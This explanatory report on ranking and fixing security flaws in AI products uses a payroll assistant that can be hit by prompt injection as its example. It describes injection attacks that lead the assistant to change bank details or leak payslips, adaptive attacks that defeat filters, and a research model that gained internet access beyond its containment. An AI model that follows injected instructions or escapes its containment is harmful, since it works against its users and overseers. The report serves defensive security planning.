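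The mixed index and access rule flaws both arise because the search never checks who is asking. Once the engineer has added that check to separate the customers, extending it to individual employees takes 6 days instead of 16. Pellworth should release the customer separation first because it removes more risk. That release comes about 52 days after the tests, roughly a week before the contract's deadline. If the contract had allowed only 50 days, Pellworth would have had to find more engineers or postpone the work on the logs.

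The injection falls to last place despite its 9.1 rating, because the attack depends on the assistant's permission to change bank details, which Pellworth removes in the first week. An attacker could still trick the assistant into sending out a payslip. If Pellworth puts the remaining loss at €100,000 and keeps the chance at 30%, the risk drops from €120,000 to €30,000. Each of the 45 days of redesign would then remove about €667 of risk, less than a day spent on the model files.

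An engineer's day could easily cost that much, but Pellworth should still do the redesign because it plans to let the assistant approve expense claims next year. Once the assistant can move money again, a successful injection will be as damaging as before.

After the access rules, the engineer spends 12 days on regression tests. The whole plan takes 120 engineer-days, which leaves 10 for surprises.

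If each risk is spread evenly over the six months and stops when the fix is in place, Pellworth would expect to lose about €512,000 with the severity order, €123,000 with the second order and €114,000 with the third. Moving just the gateway and the key accounts for three-quarters of the saving between the first order and the second. Switching from the second to the third saves less, but it also gets the logs in place by week 2 and leaves time for the tests.

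Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but some of the gaps are large enough that the ranking holds anyway. If Pellworth has overestimated the danger to the gateway tenfold, the gateway still comes out at €15,000 a day, well ahead of the index. The gap between €2,667 for the injection and €2,500 for the access rules is too small to decide which to fix first. The shared cause or the engineer's familiarity with the code is a better guide there.

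A more serious weakness of this method is that it nearly always puts quick jobs first. If testers report a new flaw that takes a day to fix every week, the engineer may never finish the 30-day project to separate customers' data. A company can protect large projects by reserving part of each week for them and letting only flaws in the three-day tier interrupt that time.

### What reopens a date?

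Pellworth's schedule is only as good as the facts behind it. The owner of a finding should set a new date when one of these things happens:

- Somebody exploits the flaw. If Pellworth learns that a criminal has altered another payroll assistant through the same software component, it can't leave the redesign until week 24.
- The agent gets a new tool, a new source of text or a wider audience. Pellworth's plan for expense claims raises the damage an injection could do, so the redesign has to be finished before the launch, even if the launch moves forward.
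- The model changes. A new version may follow injected instructions more or less often than the old one did, so the measured success rate no longer applies.
- The fix turns out to be incomplete, or a temporary mitigation stops working.

A team can easily miss changes to a model that a supplier hosts. It can ask the supplier for a version that won't change, where one is available, and rerun its tests before switching. It should also test on a schedule. Under FedRAMP, providers should check anything likely to drift from its intended state every month for Class B certification and every week for Class D, and test samples of anything new or significantly changed. A hosted model that can change without warning needs at least these checks.

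The OWASP AI Exchange suggests setting aside, but not deleting, the test attacks whose risk the company has accepted. The team can rerun them when the product changes, because a prompt that once produced only a silly answer may now get the product to approve a payment.

Reopening a finding should never push back its fix date unless new facts show that the flaw is less dangerous and a named person has agreed to the later date.

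### When is a finding closed?

The evidence a team needs depends on how it fixed the flaw, and fixes made outside the model are also easier to test. Pellworth can check the removed permission by using the assistant's credentials to send a request to change bank details directly to the payroll system. If ordinary code rejects the request, the result doesn't depend on the model's varying output, so nobody has to send 1,000 emails to test the fix.

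Even when the original attack no longer works, the team has to try other routes to the same result. Garware (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, retested PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. In version 4.6.31, the original attack on the way it loads tools failed, so someone who only replayed that attack would have marked the flaw as fixed. But a different setting still broke the same security rule. A ticket should therefore state the rule, such as "the assistant can never change bank details", as well as the attack that broke it. Garware's pilot study doesn't show how common this problem is.

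Fixes that change a model's behaviour need many more attempts. Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that an attack now succeeds less than a certain share of the time, *p*. If every test fails, the number of independent attempts it needs is:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3 ÷ *p*

If the attack does succeed once or twice, the team can still meet the target, but only with a larger sample:

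| Successful attacks in the retest | Attempts to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

The team must choose the sample size before it starts. If it keeps testing until the numbers look good, the 95% no longer holds.

Common testing routines use far fewer attempts. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each attack ten times on patched ordinary software, because some bugs appear only occasionally. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires a test to pass three to five times in a row before release. That may be enough to catch frequent failures, but five tests would miss an injection that works 2% of the time in about 90% of cases, and ten tests would miss it in about 82%.

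A retest can also be inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, gives a pass only if the whole confidence interval meets the target, and a fail only if the whole interval misses it. In its worked example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. After 50 trials the lower end of the interval is 78.9%, so the result is inconclusive. A retest in which an attack fails on all 100 attempts is also inconclusive if the target is an attack success rate below 1%. The finding should stay open until the team has run more tests.

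The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose Pellworth's assistant blocks a sender after 20 suspicious emails, and the company accepts a 5% chance that a sender succeeds before being blocked. The success rate per email must then be below about 0.26%, and showing this takes about 1,170 test attempts that all fail. An attacker with ten email addresses would still have up to a 40% chance of succeeding, so Pellworth also needs limits that apply across senders.

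**Choosing the prompts.** Testers learn less from a large sample if it repeats the same few prompts. If they write 40 versions of the malicious email and send each one 30 times without success, the 1,200 failures put the average success rate for those 40 below 0.25%. The failures are much weaker evidence about the next version somebody writes. Even if the 40 were a random sample of all the versions an attacker might try, about 7% of those could still work. Once each prompt has failed a reasonable number of times, writing new ones is more useful than repeating the old ones.

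Real attackers will keep rewriting their attacks, so a retest that stops after 50 versions could easily end before a determined attacker gives up. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a prompt-injection challenge in which teams that eventually beat a defence had made, on average, 89 unsuccessful submissions against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge. The numbers varied enormously between teams, and the averages exclude teams that never succeeded.

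**Counting successes.** The result also depends on how an attack's success is judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. This succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a method that looked only for words of refusal, but 2.7% of the time when a language model checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the answers that the first method counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

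The same researchers sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, the stricter judge found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, because more answers give it more chances to be wrong. Still, a single refusal was poor evidence that the model would always refuse.

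Pellworth can avoid most of this uncertainty by checking what the assistant did, such as whether it sent a payslip to a stranger, instead of what it wrote. The test should use the same model version, filters and permissions as the real product, as the OWASP AI Exchange advises. It should also include ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses every email would pass the security test but be useless.

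When Pellworth closes a finding about model behaviour, the ticket should therefore record the model version, the number of different prompts, the number of attempts, how many attempts succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate, and who accepted that bound. If the bound is still too high and no better fix exists, the finding stays open. The old FedRAMP rules sensibly let a provider get approval to live with a flaw it couldn't fix, unless the risk was high, but kept the flaw on the list of open risks and required the provider to reassess it periodically.

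## When is a temporary mitigation justified?

Pellworth won't finish redesigning its email assistant until week 24. Until then, it relies on a settings change made in the first week, which removed the assistant's permission to change bank details. A temporary mitigation like this is justified if it prevents more loss than it costs and the fix can't arrive soon enough to make the mitigation pointless. The type of mitigation also matters, because some work whatever the attacker writes, while others only make an attack less likely to succeed.

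### Eight measures, from strongest to weakest

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the feature or model | Every attack through it | All of its normal use | An old version or a second product still runs the same code |
| Take it off the internet | Direct requests from outsiders | Remote users and connected systems lose access | Hostile text still arrives by email or in documents |
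| Remove tools or permissions | The harmful action, whatever the prompt | The features that need them | Another tool or a shared account allows the same action |
| Require human approval | Harmful actions that the approver recognises | Staff time and delays | The approver is tired or misled |
| Block outbound data | Leaks by the blocked routes | Some links, images and integrations | An approved site passes the data on |
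| Limit the rate of requests | Fast retries and bulk theft | Some heavy but honest users lose service | The attacker waits or opens more accounts |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Attacks that resemble known ones | Computing time and false alarms | New wording gets through |
| Add monitoring | Nothing by itself, though it can cut an attack short | Storage, privacy work and staff on call | Nobody reads the alert in time |

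The order is a rule of thumb. Taking a vulnerable server off the internet works very well, but it doesn't protect an internal assistant that reads strangers' emails. Removing one of the assistant's tools is the stronger measure in that case.

Switching off the affected system works even before anybody understands the flaw, so it is a good choice for the first few hours. However, every user loses access, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 over one disputed jailbreak. Like a patch, switching the system off doesn't remove an intruder who has already broken in.

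CISA's *Internet Exposure Reduction Guidance* advises organisations to check what depends on a system before taking it off the internet, so that they don't cut off an essential service by accident. The firewall put in front of the system may also have flaws of its own. Tod Beardsley, a former section chief at CISA who now works for the security company runZero, hopes that servers behind a firewall would count as exposed once somebody discovers a flaw that makes it let everything through. But he thinks it's unclear whether they should if nobody has exploited the flaw yet.

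Human approval of 300 requests a day takes two and a half hours at 30 seconds each. An approver who catches 95% of bad requests still has a 64% chance of letting at least one through if an attacker produces 20, assuming the mistakes are independent. Approval is better kept for rare, high-stakes actions, such as a payment to a new account.

A company can restrict where an agent sends data by allowing only approved destinations. EchoLeak got past such a restriction through an approved Teams service, so the team also has to check what each approved destination does with the requests it receives.

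Rate limits mostly delay an attacker. Against an injection that works 2% of the time, a limit of 20 attempts a day leaves the attacker a 33% chance of success on the first day and a 94% chance within a week. The delay helps if somebody notices the failed attempts and blocks the sender before the week ends. A limit on actions also caps the damage when each success does little harm, since a chatbot that can issue only 20 refunds a day can't issue hundreds overnight.

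Monitoring can give the team that warning. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes. His NCSC article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. But somebody has to read the alerts promptly, which didn't happen in the break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure.

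### How well do filters hold up?

Filters are appealing because a team can often put one in front of a model within a day without disabling any features. They are least effective against attackers who keep trying.

According to David C, prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully fixable. A database separates commands from data, so if the developer writes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the user's text, the database will never run that text as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, mark untrusted text as data, or use a detector to look for injections, and David C accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder. He is wary of blocking known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly, and of any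 product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that because a filter is often a smaller model than the one it protects, an attacker can disguise an instruction in a way that only the larger model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares filters to web application firewalls, which are useful when nobody can properly secure the application but are at best a safety net against known attacks.

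A low attack success rate reported by a supplier means little unless the testers were allowed to adapt their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly used fixed or weak attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, their success rates were above 90% against most of them.

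In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Its author, Apostol Vassilev, built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a finite set of axioms can't settle every question in mathematics. Adding an axiom to close one gap leaves others, and Vassilev argues that the same happens when a developer adds a guardrail.

The proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how to find it or how long the search would take. A filter that takes attackers a month to get past may be good enough if they would spend only a day trying to reach what it protects. Vassilev's own advice is to make new attacks too expensive to find. Developers would constantly search for prompts that work, update the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one gets through. A team that chooses a filter as a stopgap therefore has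 to budget for maintaining it as well as installing it.

Filters are more useful when the team knows exactly what it wants to block. If attackers are copying one published technique, a filter for it can stop most of them for a few weeks.

### Why limits on actions hold up better

David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges can trick into misusing them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model will always be confusable, so they should assume an attacker will fool it and limit what can happen as a result. Otherwise, in the worst case, the attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

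A filter has to judge an endless variety of texts, and a single mistake may let an attack through. A limit on actions has to cover only the agent's tools, perhaps a dozen, so a tester can check them all. Ordinary code can enforce the limit the same way every time. No prompt can get Pellworth's assistant to change bank details if the payroll system rejects such requests from the assistant's account. Vassilev's claim that some prompt could defeat "any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system therefore goes too far if that infrastructure includes permissions.

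David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. While the order-lookup chatbot reads a customer's message, it can look up only that customer's orders. An assistant reading a stranger's email can do only what the company would let the stranger do, which is very little.

The rule makes agents less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that plans its tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text, and then checks each call with ordinary code. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Seven points is a small loss for an agent that handles money, though some products would lose their main feature.

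Limits on an agent's actions don't help when an attacker can do harm through a permitted action. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send email, so an attacker may get it to send out whatever else it has read. The team then has to limit the private data it can read as well. Limits on actions also don't stop an injected instruction from making a summary false, because an employee who believes the summary does the damage without the agent using any tool.

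### A break-even test

A mitigation is worth having if it prevents more loss than it costs. If a flaw causes an expected loss of *L* a day, and a mitigation costs *c* a day and prevents a share *r* of that loss, the mitigation is worth having when *r* × *L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a flaw causes an expected loss of $10,000 a day. The company could install a filter that prevents 70% of the loss and costs $1,500 a day, mostly in false alarms. Or it could switch off the affected feature, which prevents all of the loss but costs $12,000 a day in lost business.

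| | Filter | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented per day | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per day | $1,500 | $12,000 |
| Net benefit per day | $5,500 | −$2,000 |

The filter is worth having and the shutdown isn't. The filter would pay for itself even if it stopped only 15% of the loss.

If the expected loss rose to $20,000 a day, the shutdown would pass the test with a net benefit of $8,000, but the filter would still be better, at $12,500. Shutting down beats the filter only when the expected loss exceeds $35,000 a day, so the team should compare the options with each other and not just with doing nothing.

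The time it takes to build a mitigation also counts, especially if the same engineer is needed for the fix. Suppose building the filter takes two days and delays the fix by as long. The company loses $10,000 on each of those days, then $4,500 a day until the fix arrives ($3,000 in losses the filter doesn't prevent and $1,500 to run it). If the engineer starts on the fix immediately, the company loses $10,000 a day until it is done. The two plans cost the same if the fix takes about 3.6 days of work, so the engineer should skip the filter for a three-day fix.

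### When the estimates can't be trusted

The 70% figure is the most likely to mislead. Suppose testers measured it per attempt, and the filter cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.6%. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts and needs only one success still has a 95% chance of succeeding, down from near certainty. The filter prevents about 5% of the loss, or $500 a day, and costs three times what it saves. If each success causes a separate small loss, as with undeserved refunds, the filter does prevent 70% of the loss.

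The expected loss may be little more than a guess. A 1% daily chance of losing $1 million gives an expected loss of $10,000 a day, but nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance when a flaw is new and no one has attacked it. The chance can also rise sharply overnight if a researcher publishes details of the flaw.

A team can handle some of this uncertainty by testing a range of loss estimates. If the loss could be anywhere from $3,000 to $30,000 a day, and the filter does stop 70% of it, the filter is the best choice across the whole range, so the team doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the loss could be as high as $100,000 a day, another option might be better. Switching off the feature for six hours while someone checks the logs would cost about $3,000, which is a cheap way to find out more.

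Average loss is the wrong guide when the worst outcome would ruin the company or could injure someone. A 0.1% daily chance of a $10 million loss also averages $10,000 a day, but a company with $2 million in the bank wouldn't survive that loss. Companies also tend to leave losses that fall on other people out of their estimates. If a criminal diverts a month's salaries, Pellworth may lose a customer, but the employees can't pay their rent.

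### Does a mitigation meet CISA's deadline?

Under CISA's BOD 26-04, an agency meets the deadline for a flaw if its measure eliminates the flaw. Taking the system off the internet usually only extends the deadline. A filter that makes attacks less likely neither meets the deadline nor extends it.

Companies that sell mitigation tools describe the rule as more permissive. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA & Comply with CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says the directive defines remediation as any action that eliminates the vulnerability, including isolation, mitigation and uninstalling the software. Cobb's *CISA's BOD 26-04 Signals the End of Patch-Everything* (2026) says a mitigation can meet the three-day deadline without a completed patch. But the law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, reports that CISA's FAQ seems to treat the available patch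 as the default and tells agencies to contact CISA if they would have "severe difficulty" installing it.

These accounts are compatible if "eliminates" is taken literally. Uninstalling the software eliminates the flaw on that machine, but removing a server from the public internet doesn't, because an intruder on the internal network can still attack it. If removal from the internet counted as remediation, CISA wouldn't need to set a longer deadline for servers that are off the internet.

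When there is no patch, agencies can use the instructions in CISA's exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue. In an entry reproduced in WatchStack's *CISA KEV Catalog*, CISA tells agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations, or to stop using the product if there are none. An agency that prefers its own mitigation to an available patch should therefore ask CISA first.

Exposure is the only one of CISA's four answers that an agency can change by itself. Taking a system off the internet can extend the deadline by weeks or more if the flaw isn't in KEV, as in the vLLM example.

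A flaw in KEV gets 14 days at most, and one that is also automatable and gives total control gets no extra time. Cobb, who works for the security company Zafran, seems to have missed this. His example is CVE-2026-10520, a flaw in the Ivanti Sentry gateway that CISA added to KEV in June and that lets an outsider take full control without logging in. He says keeping the management interface off the internet moves the flaw out of the three-day tier, but that is true only if attackers can't automate the attack, and they usually can when no login is needed.

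The same case shows why an agency should look for intruders even when the new deadline no longer requires a search. Within days of the KEV listing, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems, had found 19 exposed Sentry installations. Attackers had already installed back doors in two of them.

Few flaws should need this kind of emergency work. In an analysis of one large agency, cited by Tenable, CISA put only 1% of vulnerability instances in the three-day category.

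### FedRAMP's rule on mitigation

FedRAMP gives cloud providers more credit for mitigations. If a provider mitigates a flaw until attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet, it doesn't have to remediate the flaw fully. Providers make both assessments themselves and can change either one, but they need evidence before they can say that an attack isn't automatable.

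Suppose strangers can use email to carry out prompt injection against a provider's assistant. If the provider stops outside email from reaching the assistant, attackers can no longer reach the flaw by that route. If staff must release each outside message, attackers can't fully automate repeated attempts. A limit of 20 messages per sender would be weak evidence that the flaw is harder to exploit, because an attacker can write from many addresses.

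CISA's dates still apply to flaws in KEV, unless there are valid technical reasons not to meet them. For other flaws, the ticket should stay open for as long as the product's safety depends on the mitigation, even after the rule no longer requires a full fix. The weakness is still in the product, and an engineer who reconnects the mailbox next year needs to know about it.

### What a defensible stopgap needs

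A stopgap needs an owner, an expiry date, a test that it works, monitoring and a planned fix. Pellworth's record for the injection could look like this:

| Condition | Pellworth's entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the assistant team, who can switch off the assistant without asking anyone |
| Expiry date | The end of week 24. If the redesign isn't ready, the assistant stops reading email unless the chief executive signs an extension. |
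| Test | Use the assistant's credentials to request a change of bank details. The payroll system must reject it. Repeat after every release. |
| Monitoring | Alert the engineer on call whenever the assistant tries to change bank details |
| Planned fix | The redesign, with 45 engineer-days reserved |

The mitigation's expiry date needs a consequence, or people will ignore it. Here, the assistant loses a feature that customers like, so somebody will ask about the redesign well before week 24.

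The test needs repeating because colleagues undo mitigations by accident. An engineer setting up the expense-claims feature might copy permissions from another service and restore the assistant's access to bank details. Pellworth should also check that ordinary pay questions still work, since a mitigation that breaks the product won't last.

Monitoring is easy in this case. No feature requires the assistant to change bank details, so any attempt to do so is either an attack or a bug, and an alert on such attempts will rarely be a false alarm. A filter's log is far less useful because it records only the attacks the filter detects.

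Some flaws have no complete fix. If a product depends on a model reading hostile text and acting on it, a better model may lower the risk without removing it. The company should then stop calling the mitigation temporary, and either maintain it permanently or drop the feature. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### OpenAI's two pauses

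OpenAI used the strongest measure in the list twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. The company wanted time to strengthen its monitoring, alignment and containment.

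On 20 September OpenAI stopped again, this time pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

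The September pause meets most of the conditions for a good stopgap. It was short, it stopped the activity while engineers worked on the containment, and a lasting restriction replaced it. Cutting off the internet limits what the model can do, so it doesn't depend on the model behaving well or on a filter recognising when it doesn't. The halt system is weaker, because somebody has to notice the problem first and a program can do a lot in 35 seconds.

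The two-week August pause looks less successful. It was partly meant to improve containment, yet a model got some internet access less than three weeks after the pause ended. That September incident may have had a different cause, but a pause achieves little unless the company tests the new safeguards before resuming work.

The safeguards are also expensive. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Nobody has a credible figure for the expected loss from a highly capable model escaping its containment, so no break-even test can show whether the money is well spent. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning could also miss a problem, because that reasoning is not always an accurate picture of the model's motives, as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said.

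Anthropic decided against a pause in August. It argued that it didn't need one as long as its existing safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That position is reasonable if a company would find out quickly that a safeguard had failed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI would.

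### Risk acceptance and its abuse

Leaving a flaw unfixed can be the right decision. Suppose Pellworth will retire an old report generator in four months, and a flaw in it has a 2% chance of causing a €50,000 loss before then. The expected loss is €1,000, so if the fix would cost €15,000, a manager can sensibly accept the risk until the retirement date.

But accepting the risk is also the easiest way to clear an overdue finding because, unlike a mitigation or a fix, it needs no engineering. Cobb describes how Zafran's software offers all three choices for every finding: steps to mitigate it, steps to fix it, and a request for an exception.

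A common abuse of temporary mitigations is to renew them repeatedly. If a flaw has a 3% chance of being exploited each month, accepting it for three months carries about a 9% chance of exploitation. Each three-month renewal appears to carry the same small risk, but over a year the chance reaches about 31%. Whoever signs a renewal should see the cumulative risk since the first acceptance, and each renewal should require a more senior signature than the last.

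A company can also accept too many risks at once. If it has accepted 30 unrelated flaws, each with a 3% chance of exploitation this year, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 60%. The company may have reached that level of risk without any one manager agreeing to it. Somebody senior should review the whole list at least twice a year.

The person who signs off on accepting a risk should be responsible for any resulting loss. A product manager with a launch next week has an incentive to accept a flaw if the support team or customers will bear the loss. A company has no right to accept some risks, such as those that the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to reduce.

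The events that reopen a fix date should also end a risk acceptance early. A team can look for abuse by comparing the dates its acceptances were signed with the fix deadlines. If most were signed in the last few days before a deadline, people are probably signing to avoid missing it.

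## Do teams rank the right flaws first and fix them in time?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from ordinary software. A few researchers have checked whether people rating AI findings agree with each other, but nobody seems to have checked whether the findings rated highest are the ones that later cause harm.

### How far do raters agree?

People who use CVSS in their jobs often disagree about the same flaw. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 of them, each of whom rated four flaws of common types with version 3.1. Raters disagreed about scope, one of the two choices that separate Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from NIST's. On each of the five flaws where the researchers compared answers about scope, roughly 60% of raters said it was unchanged and 40% said it had changed.

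Raters also disagreed about user interaction. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits. Only 58% of raters said the attack needs a user's help, although the CVSS examples indicate that it does because the victim has to open the page. EchoLeak raises the same question of whether an attack needs a user's help.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants re-rated two of the flaws they had originally rated, and 68% of them changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed level.

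The median rater spends five minutes on a CVSS score. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. A team could therefore try keeping the documents open while scoring and recording how it decides to score scope and user interaction. The study probably overstates how much raters disagree in everyday scoring, because the researchers chose metrics that experienced users had already called confusing. CVSS 4.0 has since dropped the scope metric, which may help.

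Raters agreed much better on AIVSS, the CVSS extension for agents, in what seems to be the only test of it. The test is in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. Eight outside raters each filled in the CVSS 4.0 metrics and the ten agent factors for 15 of 25 threats, and the researchers calculated the scores. Two raters' scores for the same threat fell in the same severity band 92.3% of the time.

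The raters had an easier task than they would with a real queue. They had a written rubric, two practice examples and a fixed description of the system, and they didn't have to work out what had happened from a muddled report. The bands are also wide enough that raters could disagree over a single agent factor and still end up in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80, but with only 25 threats its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true agreement could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent.

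*PrompTrend* (2025) reports a similar result for its own method of scoring attacks on language models, with a correlation of 0.82 between security researchers' ratings. Raters can agree and still be wrong, so neither result shows that a high score means more harm.

### How far do the schemes agree?

A team that switches from one public scheme to another will get a very different queue. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied four schemes to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The schemes were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that shares its name with a Microsoft rating. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Every pair of schemes agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa close to 0).

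CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures the chance of an attack, so low agreement isn't necessarily a fault. The method also made agreement between those two nearly impossible. The researchers divided both scales into ten equal bands, but EPSS gives most flaws a very low probability, and the CVSS scores for these flaws were mostly high.

Tied scores are a bigger practical problem. A search for the 20 flaws with the highest CVSS scores returned 198, because so many had the same score as the twentieth. If a manager tells the team to "start with the top 20", the order of the tied flaws in the spreadsheet will largely determine which ones get fixed first.

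SSVC gave a much shorter list when the raters assumed a medium impact on the organisation's work and the public. It put eight flaws in the top category, and attackers had exploited all eight. But the raters used a KEV listing as their evidence of exploitation, so this doesn't show that SSVC can pick out flaws before they are attacked.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied the schemes to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015, and they disagreed there too. EPSS scores for substation equipment were very low because criminals can rarely make money from attacking it. A grid operator whose likely attacker is a foreign state can take little reassurance from those scores. A company whose AI system would interest an unusual attacker should be equally wary of a low EPSS score.

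### Which ranking catches the flaws attackers use?

*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) is the fairest recent comparison of CVSS and EPSS because it gives both the same budget and uses only what a team could have known at the time. The researchers reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication and excluded any flaw already in KEV. They then took the top 5% of flaws under each scheme and counted how many CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

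| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to rank | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks allowed for each scheme | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the EPSS picks | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in the CVSS picks | 5 | 4 |
| Range for CVSS if ties fall differently | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| In neither set of picks | 21 | 6 |

Picking 5% at random would have caught about 2 of the 40, so EPSS did eight times better than chance in 2025 and CVSS two or three times better. The 2026 group is too small to show which scheme did better. In each period, more than half of the flaws were missed by both schemes. The test used EPSS version 4, and version 5 may do better.

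Tie-breaking decided most of the CVSS list here too. In 2025, flaws scoring exactly 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places, and the researchers had to choose among them by publication date. A company can break ties with better information, such as whether outsiders can reach its server.

Most of the CVSS scores in the ranking came from software vendors and other outside scorers. When the researchers removed those scores, CVSS caught only 1 of the 40 flaws in 2025 and none of the 11 in 2026. Teams that read only NIST's own scores will probably find more scores missing now that the agency has stopped trying to analyse every CVE.

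The flaws left out of the ranking may matter more than the ones in it. CISA had listed 70 of the 2025 flaws by day 7 and 92 by day 30, then listed 40 more over the following six months. A team that ranks its backlog once a month will therefore see most of these flaws only after attacks have begun, whichever score it uses.

EPSS looks much worse in the study by Koscinski and colleagues, but the study measures it against an unreasonably high threshold, a score of 0.5. Only 19.9% of the 1,226 KEV flaws it examined had ever reached that score before being listed. Another 22.4% had no score at all before then, which is a real gap. One flaw in the comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo scored just 0.035 a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%, and it entered KEV less than three months later. Teams should use EPSS to rank flaws rather than wait for a high score.

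Neither scheme is good at predicting which flaws will be exploited fastest. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had EPSS scores below 10%. CVSS severity didn't separate fast attacks from slow ones either. For flaws published in 2019 to 2021, the median time to exploitation was around 550 days in every severity band, and for those published in 2024 to 2026 it was between 3 and 11 days. Grouping flaws by publication year exaggerates this fall, because slow attacks on recent flaws haven't happened yet. The Zero Day Clock figures have the same bias.

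### Has anyone tested the scores on AI flaws?

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 published attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft. They used CVSS, SSVC and two older methods, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. The scores varied little from attack to attack, and the researchers concluded that the schemes can't tell these attacks apart.

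That conclusion is plausible for jailbreaks, whose main harm CVSS doesn't measure, but the study is weak evidence for it. Three language models supplied the scores, and averaging tends to smooth out differences. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and checked the method on nine known CVEs. The averaged CVSS ratings matched the official ones exactly for seven, but those official ratings may have been in the models' training data. The study also scored techniques rather than findings, so the scores can't reflect what a particular product can read and do.

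No study appears to have tested whether AIVSS, Anthropic's jailbreak scale or any other AI-specific score predicts real harm. Such a study would be hard to run inside one company. About 0.1% of the flaws in the 2025 comparison later entered KEV. Even if attackers exploited AI findings at 20 times that rate, a company with 200 findings would expect only four to be exploited, too few to compare one score with another.

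Acting on a score also makes it hard to tell whether the score was right. If a company fixes its highest-rated findings first, attackers may never get the chance to use them, so an accurate score can look wrong. To check the scores, researchers would need records from many companies showing each finding's score, how long it stayed open and whether anybody attacked it.

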